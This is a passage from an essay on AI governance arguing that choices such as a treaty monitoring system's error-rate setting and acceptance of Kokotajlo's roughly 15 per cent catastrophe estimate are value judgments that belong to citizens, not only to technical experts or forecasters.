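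Some decisions that look technical also depend on values. Suppose engineers can set a treaty's monitoring system in two ways. The strict setting catches 99 per cent of violations and makes ten false accusations a year. The lenient one catches 90 per cent and makes one. If a country attempts a violation once every ten years, the strict setting catches one more violation about every 111 years and makes about 1,000 more false accusations in that time. That might be worthwhile if a missed violation could end in human extinction, but not if a false accusation could start a nuclear war. Engineers can measure the error rates, but they have no special authority to decide which setting to use.

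Citizens' opinions are also evidence of whether a plan is feasible. If Canadian voters would vote out any government that accepted Chinese data centres, that part of the plan won't work, however well the engineers design it. That decision belongs to the voters, though specialists in public opinion can estimate how they would react.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even with Plan A in place. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks every alternative is worse. Other forecasters can dispute his estimate and his claim that the alternatives are worse. But a good forecasting record doesn't give anyone special authority on whether a few governments may accept that risk on behalf of eight billion people.
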